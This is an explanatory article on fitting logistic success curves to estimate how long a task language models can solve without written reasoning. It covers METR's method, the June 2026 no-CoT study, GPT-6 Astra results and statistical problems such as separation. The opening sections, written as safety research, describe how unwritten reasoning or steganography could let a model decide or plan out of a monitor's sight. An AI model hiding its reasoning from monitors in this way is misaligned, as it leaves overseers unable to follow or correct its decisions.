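# Fitting success curves to estimate how long a task language models can solve without written reasoning

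## What an answer-only time horizon is and what data it is built from

An answer-only time horizon is an estimate of how hard a task a language model can solve without first writing down any reasoning, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes a suitable person. A model with a three-minute horizon gets about half its answers right on tasks that take that person three minutes. To estimate the horizon, researchers give a model many tasks with known human completion times, record which ones it solves, and fit a curve of success against human time.

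A language model produces text in tokens, each about as long as a short word, and runs its whole network once for every token. A single run can do only a limited amount of computation. Most current models overcome this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer, sometimes over thousands of tokens. The model reads back its intermediate results and builds on them. In an answer-only response, which researchers mostly call "no-CoT" (for "no chain of thought"), the model answers without writing any reasoning first, so any working has to happen inside the network.

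Human time is the measured or estimated time that a suitable person needs to solve a task, and the success rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, and it is always shorter. "Time horizon" without a percentage usually means the 50% time horizon.

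The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model spends working on it. METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, warns against confusing the two in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The gap is wider for answer-only responses, where a horizon of "three minutes" may correspond to a reply of one token.

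### Why researchers measure it

Interest in answer-only time horizons comes from safety work. Developers increasingly run language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often use a second model to monitor the first. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the monitor typically reviews the agent's actions together with the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The monitor can't see reasoning that is never written out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, notes that when a model can do without a chain of thought, the monitor in effect has only its actions to judge.

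The answer-only horizon estimates how long a task a model can solve without written reasoning. The main study so far, from June 2026, is announced in Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The team recommends that AI companies track the horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do unseen. It is a lower bound for two reasons. Models trained to reason at length may do badly when forced to answer at once, so better prompting could raise the result. A model might also learn to encode reasoning in innocent-looking text, known as steganography, and so get more done than the answer-only test allows. The horizon measures only ability, and Ward and colleagues do not claim that current models hide their reasoning.

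Ward and colleagues suggest that a three-minute time horizon might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too short for long-term plotting. This is plausible, but it assumes that puzzles and scheming that take humans the same time are about equally hard for a model, which a fitted curve cannot establish. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers use answer-only ability as one of two proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model. The other is the model's control over what its chain of thought contains, and they call both proxies imperfect.

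### Origin in tests of agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the original time horizon at METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, before there was an answer-only version. It was for agents that may reason in writing, use tools and correct their mistakes. They wanted a scale that would outlast any one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Models soon reach the top of a benchmark, and a score on an easy benchmark has no clear relation to a score on a hard one. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans gives both benchmarks a common unit.

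Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. These included 66 single-step tasks that took people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds). Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation took people 9 minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool with custom graphics-chip code took 8 hours. The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and each task's human time was the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so the geometric mean of 1 minute and 4 minutes is 2 minutes.) For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates instead. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. The resulting 50% time horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and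 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

### The June 2026 study

Ward and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and three partner programmes applied this method without the chain of thought. Their work extends earlier answer-only research by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the study. They evaluated 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related topics such as steganography and reasoning about scheming. To keep the models from writing out their reasoning, they wrote prompts for each benchmark and added structured-output constraints, which force a reply into a fixed format with no room for working.

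Some of the benchmarks require a single token, some a longer piece of text, and some a series of actions over several turns. These formats affect how strictly a task is "answer-only". A model that has to write a program can do some of its thinking in the program, and a model that acts over several turns can reconsider the problem at each turn. Neither is possible when the answer is a single number. The headline horizon for GPT-5.5 therefore comes from 32 short-answer benchmarks, according to the follow-up post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

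Ward and colleagues defined human time as the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil but no help from a language model. Some benchmarks came with such data. For others the team ran small trials, and for the rest it showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it to estimate the missing ones. The announcement does not give the share of questions in each group or describe who took part in the trials. Both matter because the time needed for a chess puzzle or a graduate physics question varies widely from person to person.

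On this scale, GPT-5.5, the best of the 14 models, has a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour.

### Reasoning tokens as a second scale

Ward and colleagues also measured each question's length in reasoning tokens. They had o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, attempt each question eight times with a chain of thought, and took the fewest reasoning tokens used in any successful attempt as the question's length. They then fitted the same kind of curve with tokens in place of human time. GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions of about 1,500 o3-mini tokens, or roughly 500 tokens for each minute of its human-time horizon.

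The token scale doesn't require anyone to guess how long a person would take, but it rates a type of task as hard if o3-mini happens to be long-winded on it, even if people find it easy. Because the scale takes the minimum over eight attempts, a single lucky guess after a few tokens also makes a question look short. Ward and colleagues dropped questions that o3-mini failed all eight times. They report that answer-only models rarely solve such questions, so dropping them removes few successes but many failures at the hard end. The human-time and token horizons are best read as separate ratings of difficulty, each with its own errors, rather than as a way to convert between minutes and tokens.

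### Models newer than GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 is no longer the strongest model in this respect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on 37 of the benchmarks, which were run four days after the release. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 28%.

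Astra's scores are too high to measure its horizon reliably, because it got at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite has few long tasks on which it might fail. A fit to the real short-answer results gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. They roughly judge the horizon to be between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The test conditions also differed slightly between models. Astra answered each question once, while GPT-5.5 had eight tries, and Astra received a new prompt with an instruction to put the final answer in its first token.

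In a separate measurement on competition mathematics, reported in OpenAI's system card, the AI Security Institute found an answer-only horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute adds that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate its result. Even allowing for that, OpenAI has since far surpassed GPT-5.5, which has a three-minute horizon. GPT-5.5 is still more useful for studying the method because it fails many of its tasks.

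### From a list of runs to odds and log time

The input to the fit for a model is a list of tasks, with the human time, number of runs and number of successes for each. The list below is invented, but it uses eight runs per question, the same number GPT-5.5 had.

| Task | Human time | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two three-digit numbers | 10 seconds | 8 | 8 |
| One-step word problem | 30 seconds | 8 | 7 |
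| Three-step word problem | 2 minutes | 8 | 5 |
| Small logic puzzle | 5 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| Competition problem | 15 minutes | 8 | 1 |
| Hard competition problem | 1 hour | 8 | 0 |

The success rate falls from 63% at 2 minutes to 38% at 5 minutes, so the 50% time horizon must lie between 2 and 5 minutes. To estimate it more precisely, we have to assume how success falls as tasks get longer. A straight line through the success rates is unsuitable because it predicts rates above 100% for very short tasks and below zero for very long ones.

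The usual remedy is to work with odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: a rate of 50% gives odds of 1, a rate of 80% gives odds of 4, and a rate of 20% gives odds of ¼. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the success rate. They are 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. Since log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, a straight line in log-odds never predicts an impossible rate. Turned back into success rates, such a line becomes the S-shaped logistic curve.

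Human time needs a similar change of scale. The tasks run from a few seconds to hours, and an extra minute matters far more for a ten-second task than for an eight-hour one. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps represent equal ratios, so going from 30 seconds to 1 minute is the same size step as going from 4 hours to 8. In the invented list, the log-odds are 1.95 at 30 seconds, 0.51 at 2 minutes, −0.51 at 5 minutes and −1.95 at 15 minutes. Per minute of human time, they fall by 0.96 over the first gap, 0.34 over the second and 0.14 over the third, which is far from a straight line. Per unit of the natural logarithm of human time, they fall by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which is close to a straight line. The 50% time horizon is then halfway between 2 and 5 minutes on the logarithmic scale, at about 3 minutes and 10 seconds.

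The logarithm also has some empirical support. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success across their tasks. Individual models' results are less orderly than the invented list. For example, METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes that always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given human time therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite, and only partly on chance within each task.

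The first and last rows of the list can't be plotted on a graph of log-odds. Eight successes in eight runs give odds of 8 to 0, whose logarithm is infinite, and with no successes the logarithm is minus infinity. Both rows still carry information, so the fit has to use the counts of successes and failures directly.

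## How the logistic curve is fitted

The curve that Kwa and colleagues fit to each model's results has two unknowns, a horizon and a slope:

p = σ( β (ln h − ln t) )

Here t is the human time of a task and p is the predicted chance that the model solves it. The 50% time horizon is h, in the same unit as t. The slope, β (beta), is how fast the log-odds of success fall as the natural logarithm of human time rises. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability. The same formula without logarithms is

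p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

which makes the odds of success (h/t)^β. When a task's human time equals h, the ratio h/t is 1. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, the odds are even and the predicted success rate is 50% whatever the slope. That is why h is the 50% time horizon.

For example, if h = 3 minutes and β = 1, the odds of success are 3 divided by the human time in minutes. This horizon is about the one that Ward and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, and a slope of 1 keeps the arithmetic easy.

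| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 9 | 90% |
| 1 minute | 3 | 75% |
| 3 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 9 minutes | 1/3 | 25% |
| 27 minutes | 1/9 | 10% |

With a slope of 1, each tripling of human time divides the odds of success by three. A slope of 2 would divide them by nine, so a curve with the same 3-minute horizon would drop from 90% success at 1 minute to 10% at 9 minutes. With a slope of 0.5 and the same horizon, success would drop only from 63% to 37% over that range.

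Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which rescales the slope without changing the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the log-odds as a constant minus β log₂ t, so β is the fall in log-odds each time human time doubles. A doubling adds 0.693 to the natural logarithm, so a natural-log slope of 1 becomes 0.693 in base 2. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also measures the slope per doubling and gives an average of roughly 0.6 on METR's software tasks. This is equivalent to a natural-log slope of about 0.87, a little shallower than the example curve.

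### Scoring a curve against the results

For any choice of h and β, the formula gives a chance of success on every task. In the invented list of six tasks above, the three-step word problem takes people 2 minutes, and the model solved it in five of eight runs. The example curve predicts a 60% chance of success per run, so the probability of that particular sequence of five successes and three failures is 0.6⁵ × 0.4³, or about 0.005. Multiplying these probabilities across all the tasks gives the likelihood of the curve, which is the probability of the whole set of results if the curve were true.

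The product is tiny, so statisticians add logarithms instead. Each task contributes its number of successes times ln p, plus its number of failures times ln(1 − p), and the sum over all tasks is the log-likelihood. The contributions for the example curve are as follows.

| Human time | Successes in 8 runs | Predicted rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 | 95% | −0.43 |
| 30 seconds | 7 | 86% | −3.02 |
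| 2 minutes | 5 | 60% | −5.30 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 38% | −5.29 |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 17% | −3.07 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 5% | −0.39 |

The first and last rows have infinite observed log-odds, but this no longer causes a problem. The total of −17.5 is useful for comparing curves. It means little by itself, because even a perfect curve cannot predict the outcome of each run. A curve with the same slope and a horizon of 10 minutes scores −22.2. The difference of 4.7 means that these results are about 110 times as probable under the three-minute curve.

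Multiplying the runs' probabilities together treats the runs as independent, an assumption Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong" for METR's data. They calculate that if the runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would have had the same outcome for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share was 83%. They add that the fitted curve can still be right even if repeated runs mostly agree, because it describes average success at each human time. However, error bars that count every run as new evidence would be too narrow.

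### Weights for families of similar tasks

Tasks also come in families, which are groups of similar tasks whose results tend to rise and fall together. One of METR's families asks for crosswords of various sizes. A model that can make a 3-by-3 crossword is more likely to manage a 5-by-5 one, so the second result adds less information than a result on an unrelated task would. Kwa and colleagues therefore give each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. The quantity to maximise becomes

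log-likelihood = Σ w [ S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p) ],

where the sum runs over tasks, w is the task's weight and S is the share of runs that succeeded. Using shares in place of counts means that a task with more runs doesn't get more weight.

Each task has a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 gets ¼ per task, or 4 in total. This is a compromise between 16, the right total if the tasks were unrelated, and 1, the right total if a model always solved all of them or none. METR found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10% in its current suite, which has about 230 tasks in about 80 families.

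The answer-only study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives every benchmark the same total weight. A benchmark of 50 questions therefore counts as much as one of 5,000, and each question in the smaller benchmark counts a hundred times as much as one in the larger. This keeps a few huge benchmarks from dominating the result, but it makes the result sensitive to errors in a small benchmark's human times.

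### The search for h and β

Multiplying out the formula gives log-odds of a − β ln t, where a = β ln h. This is a straight line in ln t, so fitting it by maximum likelihood is ordinary logistic regression. The log-likelihood normally has a single peak, so a program can start from any values of a and β and adjust them until the likelihood stops increasing. The horizon is then e^(a/β).

At the peak, the curve predicts as many successes in total as the model achieved, and its errors show no overall trend with task length. (With weights, both conditions apply to weighted totals.) The example curve nearly meets the first condition on the invented list, predicting 23.95 successes against an actual 24. It fails the second because the model's success rate falls more steeply than the curve. The curve predicts 7.6 successes at 10 seconds, where the model had 8, and 0.4 at 1 hour, where the model had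 none.

Newton's method corrects this quickly, using the curvature of the log-likelihood to choose each step. The slope goes from 1 to 1.24, then 1.31, then 1.32, where it stays. The horizon moves only from 3 minutes to 3 minutes and 3 seconds. The log-likelihood rises to −17.05, which makes the results only 1.6 times as probable as under the example curve, so 48 runs on six tasks are too few to distinguish a slope of 1 from 1.3.

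The search can fail in two ways. If successes and failures split cleanly by human time, there is no peak and the best slope is infinite. This is a particular risk for short horizons. If success hardly depends on human time, the slope is close to zero, and the horizon, which is calculated by dividing by the slope, could be almost anything. METR's 2025 comparison of domains excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a base-2 slope below 0.25, which means that doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. For its uncertainty estimates, the GPT-6 Astra follow-up similarly discards any resampled dataset in which the 90th and 10th percentiles of success per question are less than 30 percentage points apart.

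The logistic curve has only two parameters to cover tasks that take from seconds to hours. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which can lower its predicted success rate on short tasks even if results on those tasks haven't changed. METR (2026) acknowledges this and would prefer a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one, but its own suite has too few to support more than a couple of extra parameters. METR also needs fitting to be fast, because it runs around 300,000 fits each time it reproduces its results, mostly to calculate confidence intervals.

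### How the method differs from item response theory

The logistic formula comes from item response theory, the statistics of exams. If 200 students sit a paper of 50 questions, the percentage each gets right depends on how hard the questions happened to be. Item response theory separates the two by estimating an ability for every student and a difficulty for every question, all from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its common two-parameter form,

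p = σ( (ability − difficulty) × slope ),

each question has its own slope, which measures how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones.

Kwa and colleagues keep the formula but set difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it, so ability becomes the logarithm of the horizon. They also fit one slope per model instead of one per task, which leaves many fewer slopes to estimate because there are far more tasks than models. With these changes, one model's horizon doesn't depend on how other models did, whereas in item response theory new answers can change the estimated difficulty of the questions and therefore everyone's estimated ability.

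Measuring difficulty in human time also gives ability a unit. Abilities in item response theory have no natural scale, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as a way to anchor the scale to something outside the test, and cite the Lexile system for reading ability as an earlier example. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, has no such anchor, so it can combine many benchmarks that lack human times, but its scores are harder to interpret than minutes.

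Using human time as the measure of difficulty means that two tasks with the same human time count as equally hard. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a blog post that refits METR's results with item response theory, relaxes this assumption. It gives each task a difficulty that depends partly on human time and partly on a random amount specific to that task. The random part is large. In the comments, the post's author mentions a sizeable share of tasks that are as hard for models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

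METR's statisticians replied that their simpler fit accounts for this scatter through the slope, β. If a model solved every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, but tasks of equal length varied widely in difficulty, its success rate would still fall gradually as human time increased, and the fitted slope would be shallow. So β depends on the tasks as well as the model, and a shallow slope does not show that a model is erratic.

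### METR's regularization mistake

Until March 2026, METR's code did not maximise the log-likelihood by itself. It maximised

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10.

Subtracting β² is a form of regularization, a penalty meant to keep a small dataset from producing extreme estimates. This penalty pulled slopes toward zero, which made every fitted curve somewhat too shallow. METR corrected this on 3 March, according to its log of updates. The penalty is still in the code, but its effect is negligible because C is now 100,000.

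The penalty did not include the horizon, and on some data it would hardly have changed the horizon. On the invented list, it would cut the slope from 1.32 to 1.12 and shorten the horizon by one second. The horizon there lies in the middle of the tasks, and successes and failures on both sides constrain the curve, so it pivots around roughly that point when the slope changes.

A horizon near the edge of the range of task lengths is less reliable. Suppose that nearly all the tasks take about 1 minute and the model solves 75% of them. The example curve, which has a slope of 1, passes through that point and reaches 50% at 3 minutes. If a penalty reduces the slope to 0.8, the curve must still pass through 75% at 1 minute, but it then falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 3 minutes and 57 seconds. Now suppose that nearly all the tasks take about 9 minutes and the model solves 25% of them. The horizon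 is then shorter than the tasks, and the same reduction in slope lowers it from 3 minutes to 2 minutes and 17 seconds.

METR's strongest models are like the first case, since most of its tasks are shorter than their horizons, and its weakest models are like the second. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, with little effect in between. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in METR's analysis, was the most exposed to the penalty. METR first published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for it, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's page. METR's corrected estimate is 11 hours and 59 minutes, about 17% less.

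Kwa and colleagues tried different strengths of penalty in 2025 and reported that the growth trend was not sensitive to them. But they were testing the trend across models, most of which then had horizons well inside the range of task lengths. Their result therefore gave little indication of how the penalty would affect an individual estimate once a model's horizon reached the edge of that range.

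METR's work on other domains also shows that the estimated horizon depends on the slope. For many public benchmarks, METR had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the slope and the horizon. It therefore assumed the average base-2 slope of 0.6 and chose the horizon that made the predicted average score match the real one. On METR's own tasks, this usually came within 25% of the full fit. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the method greatly overestimated o4-mini's horizon from its high overall score.

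### One slope for all models

There was never a good reason to pull slopes towards zero, but METR saw a better case for pulling them towards their average. A slope estimated from one model's results is noisy, and the other models' results might help to steady it. When METR tried this, predictions improved as the pull grew stronger. At the limit every model has the same slope, and only the horizon differs:

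p = σ( β (ln h_model − ln t) ), with a single β.

With a shared slope, a better model's curve is a weaker model's curve shifted to the right, so its predicted success rate is higher at every human time. Separate slopes allow curves to cross. For example, a model with a horizon of 4 minutes and a slope of 0.6 would have a longer horizon than the example model but a lower success rate on 20-second tasks (82% versus 90%). Such a crossing may be real or may come from noise in the two slopes.

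METR compared the options by cross-validation. For each model and task family, it refitted the curve without that model's results on the family, then used the curve to predict them. Leaving out only single tasks would make the predictions too easy, because near-identical tasks from the same family could remain in the data. METR scored the predictions by the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates and by the log-likelihood of the omitted results. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best on both measures out of about a dozen kinds of curve, including several that are not logistic. Several others, including the logistic curve with separate slopes, came close.

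Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 228 tasks and 26 models, using four measures of error and three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared slope had lower error than separate slopes in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was a measure that depends only on where the 50% horizons fall, with all tasks weighted equally. The shared slope had lower error on that measure under the other two weightings, so the exception is weak evidence against a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian adopted the shared-slope fit as their baseline. They note that it closely resembles the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, in which all questions have the same slope.

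Choosing between a shared slope and a separate one for each model can change the horizon more than the regularization mistake did. METR's figures imply a horizon for Opus 4.6 of a little over 8 hours with the shared slope, about 30% below the 12 hours it gets with its own. The gap is large because the horizon is again near the edge of the range of task lengths, and the model's own slope is shallower than the shared one, so its curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The two methods should differ much less for models in the middle of the range.

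All this evidence comes from agents working on software tasks. METR's comparison of domains found that slopes were about the same for weak and strong models on those tasks and on LiveCodeBench, which supports using one slope for all models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the slope became shallower as models approached the top score, because the best models did little worse on longer questions than on shorter ones. Many answer-only benchmarks resemble GPQA more than software projects, so a single slope might fit them less well. The GPT-6 Astra follow-up uses the June 2026 study's method of fitting a separate slope for each model. This avoids assuming that models share a slope, but each slope is then estimated from only one model's results.

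## What happens when few tasks lie below a few minutes

Fitting a separate slope for each model requires results on tasks both shorter and longer than that model's horizon, preferably close to it. METR's suite has very few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes. GPT-5.5's answer-only horizon of about 3 minutes falls inside that range.

### The gap in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues took most of their longer tasks from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, and most take more than 4 minutes. Models released before 2023 solved almost none of them, so the researchers wrote the 66 single-step tasks to measure those models. Most of the single-step tasks take people 2 to 15 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the gap between the two sets limits how well they can measure horizons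 within it.

The 66 short questions also come from only five families, so with METR's family weights they count for no more than about 18 unrelated tasks. METR has since enlarged the suite, but all 73 new tasks came from HCAST, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The breakdown in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) still has 66 short tasks.

Success rates drop sharply from one set to the other, as these averages from Kwa and colleagues show.

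| Model | Short tasks | HCAST tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |

Some of the drop is unsurprising, since HCAST tasks run up to 30 hours. But Kwa and colleagues also note an abrupt drop in success between tasks of under a minute and tasks of over a minute, which a smooth curve does not reproduce. The two sets differ in kind too. A short question needs one reply, whereas an HCAST task requires the model to operate a computer by writing commands in a fixed format, which GPT-3 often got wrong. Such a model would fail a two-minute HCAST task for reasons that have little to do with the task's length, yet fitting one curve across the gap means treating the whole drop as an effect of how long the tasks take humans.

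The short tasks also strengthen the overall relation between human time and success. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post that criticizes how people use METR's results, one reader removed the short tasks and recalculated R², the share of the variation in average success that a straight line in log human time explains. R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but the slope of the line barely changed. One of METR's researchers replied that a narrower range of task lengths lowers R² even when the trend is real, and that METR built the short tasks for this reason. This is correct, and the stable slope supports it. But a line fitted to two distant groups of tasks can have a high R² however success varies between them, so the R² of 0.83 is not evidence about the curve inside the gap.

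The post is about having too few tasks at longer lengths. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of the tasks of 1 to 2 hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes, apparently because it failed all six tasks of 2 to 4 hours. With so few tasks near the horizon, a few results can change the estimate substantially.

### A horizon between two clusters

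Suppose, as an extreme case, that a suite has only 10-second and 4-minute tasks, and that a model like GPT-3.5 solves 95% of the 10-second tasks and 1% of the 4-minute tasks.

At 10 seconds, the odds of success are 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the log-odds are ln 19 = 2.94. At 4 minutes, the odds are 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, and the log-odds are −4.60. The log-odds therefore fall by 7.54 from one cluster to the other. Human time rises by a factor of 24, which is 3.18 on the natural-log scale, so the slope is

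β = 7.54 / 3.18 = 2.37.

The horizon is the human time at which the log-odds reach zero. Starting from 10 seconds, they have to fall by 2.94, which takes 2.94 / 2.37 = 1.24 units of log time. Hence

h = 10 seconds × e^1.24 ≈ 35 seconds.

The same steps work for any two clusters. If the human times are t₁ and t₂ and the log-odds are L₁ and L₂, then

h = t₁ × (t₂/t₁)^( L₁ / (L₁ − L₂) ).

With two clusters and two unknowns, the best-fitting curve passes exactly through both clusters' success rates, no matter how many tasks each cluster has. The next table applies the formula to slightly different results.

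| Success at 10 seconds | Success at 4 minutes | Slope | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 2.37 | 35 seconds |
| 98% | 1% | 2.67 | 43 seconds |
| 95% | 0.1% | 3.10 | 26 seconds |
| 95% | 0% | infinite | approaches 10 seconds |
| 100% | 0% | infinite | anything between 10 seconds and 4 minutes |

Solving two more of 66 short tasks raises the success rate from 95% to 98%, and this alone lengthens the horizon by about a quarter. If there are 97 longer tasks with eight runs each, a 1% success rate is about eight successful runs and 0.1% is about one. Seven stray successes on 4-minute tasks can therefore lengthen the horizon from 26 seconds to 35. These effects are large because a small change in a success rate near 0% or 100% is a large change in log-odds. The step from 95% to 98% is as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 72%.

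In the fourth row, the log-odds at 4 minutes are minus infinity. A steeper curve fits the failures at 4 minutes better, but it must still pass through 95% at 10 seconds. As the curve gets steeper, the point where it crosses 50%, which is the estimated horizon, moves towards 10 seconds. This happens even though the model fails only one 10-second task in 20 and nobody has tested it on a 20-second task.

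The estimates in the first three rows also depend on the assumption that the curve is logistic. METR has tried an alternative on its own data, the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. A Cauchy curve through 95% at 10 seconds and 1% at 4 minutes reaches 50% at 17 seconds, half the logistic estimate. Both curves match the two success rates exactly, so these results give no reason to prefer either.

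METR's real data are less extreme than this, because its short tasks range from 1 to 30 seconds and any fall in success within that range helps determine the slope. But when a model solves nearly all the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, the shape of the curve still mostly determines where in the gap the horizon falls.

### Separation and its remedies

The last two rows are examples of what statisticians call separation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) gives the standard definitions, which date from 1984. For time horizons, separation is complete if every run below some human time succeeds and every run above it fails. It is quasi-complete if the same is true except that both successes and failures occur at the dividing time itself, as they do at 10 seconds in the fourth row. Maximum likelihood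 gives an infinite estimate if and only if the data are separated in one of these two ways.

For the model that solves every 10-second task and no 4-minute task, a curve with a slope of 2 and a horizon of 49 seconds, midway between the clusters on the logarithmic scale, predicts 96% success at 10 seconds and 4% at 4 minutes. Doubling the slope improves the predictions to 99.8% and 0.2%, and every further increase improves them again. Increasing the slope also keeps improving the predictions of a curve with a horizon of 20 seconds or 2 minutes, so the data cannot determine which of these horizons is right.

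Software may not flag the problem. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a similar model to the results of 262 basketball games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so the correct estimate of their strength was minus infinity. The program returned −19.24 with a standard error of 845 and gave no warning. A routine significance test on those numbers found no evidence that Philadelphia was weaker than a team that had won 13 of its 17 games. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* points out that such values are largely arbitrary and depend on when the program stops searching. A program that estimates time horizons could likewise return a horizon that looks precise but depends on the program's stopping rule.

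Separation can also appear when researchers resample their data to estimate uncertainty, even if the original data overlap. Suppose all of a model's successes on 97 longer tasks come from one task. A random sample of 97 drawn from these tasks with replacement misses that task about 37% of the time, and then contains no successes.

A common remedy is a penalty that David Firth proposed in 1993. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the program maximises

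log-likelihood + ½ ln |XᵀWX|.

The matrix XᵀWX measures how much information the runs provide about the two parameters, and the vertical bars denote its determinant. A run whose outcome is certain in advance provides no information. As the slope approaches infinity, each predicted success rate approaches 0% or 100%, so the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm approaches minus infinity. An infinitely steep curve therefore can't maximise the penalised likelihood, and Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimates are always finite. They also prove that the penalty pulls the predictions as a whole towards 50%.

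With two clusters, the determinant is proportional to p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the predicted success rates. The penalty then has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to each cluster. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) describes the same rule for two-by-two tables. This rule makes the penalised horizon easy to calculate for the model that solves every 10-second task and no 4-minute task.

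| Runs at 10 seconds (all succeed) | Runs at 4 minutes (all fail) | Penalised horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 34 seconds |
| 100 | 100 | 49 seconds |
| 200 | 20 | 71 seconds |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. The horizon doubles only because the researchers ran more tasks of one length than of the other. The added half-failure implies a success rate of about 98% after 20 successes and 99.8% after 200, so with more successes the curve starts higher and falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty makes the horizon finite, but the design of the experiment and the choice of penalty determine its value.

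The fourth row of the earlier table behaves similarly. With 95 successes in 100 runs at 10 seconds and none in 100 runs at 4 minutes, the penalised horizon is 30 seconds. Penalties of the same form but different strength also keep the estimate finite. Adding one success and one failure to each cluster gives 33 seconds, and adding a twentieth of each gives 24 seconds.

A prior distribution, which sets how plausible each slope is before any data are seen, has much the same effect. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) recommends a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5 for the slope, which favours moderate values but allows an occasional large one. No prior can be neutral here, because under separation the data rule out shallow slopes but fit all very steep ones almost equally well. Carlisle Rainey proves in a technical appendix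 that the probability of very large slopes after seeing the data is therefore proportional to their prior probability. In *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2016), Rainey also found that Firth's penalty, which is equivalent to a prior, often adds too much information. It can give smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even very sceptical priors.

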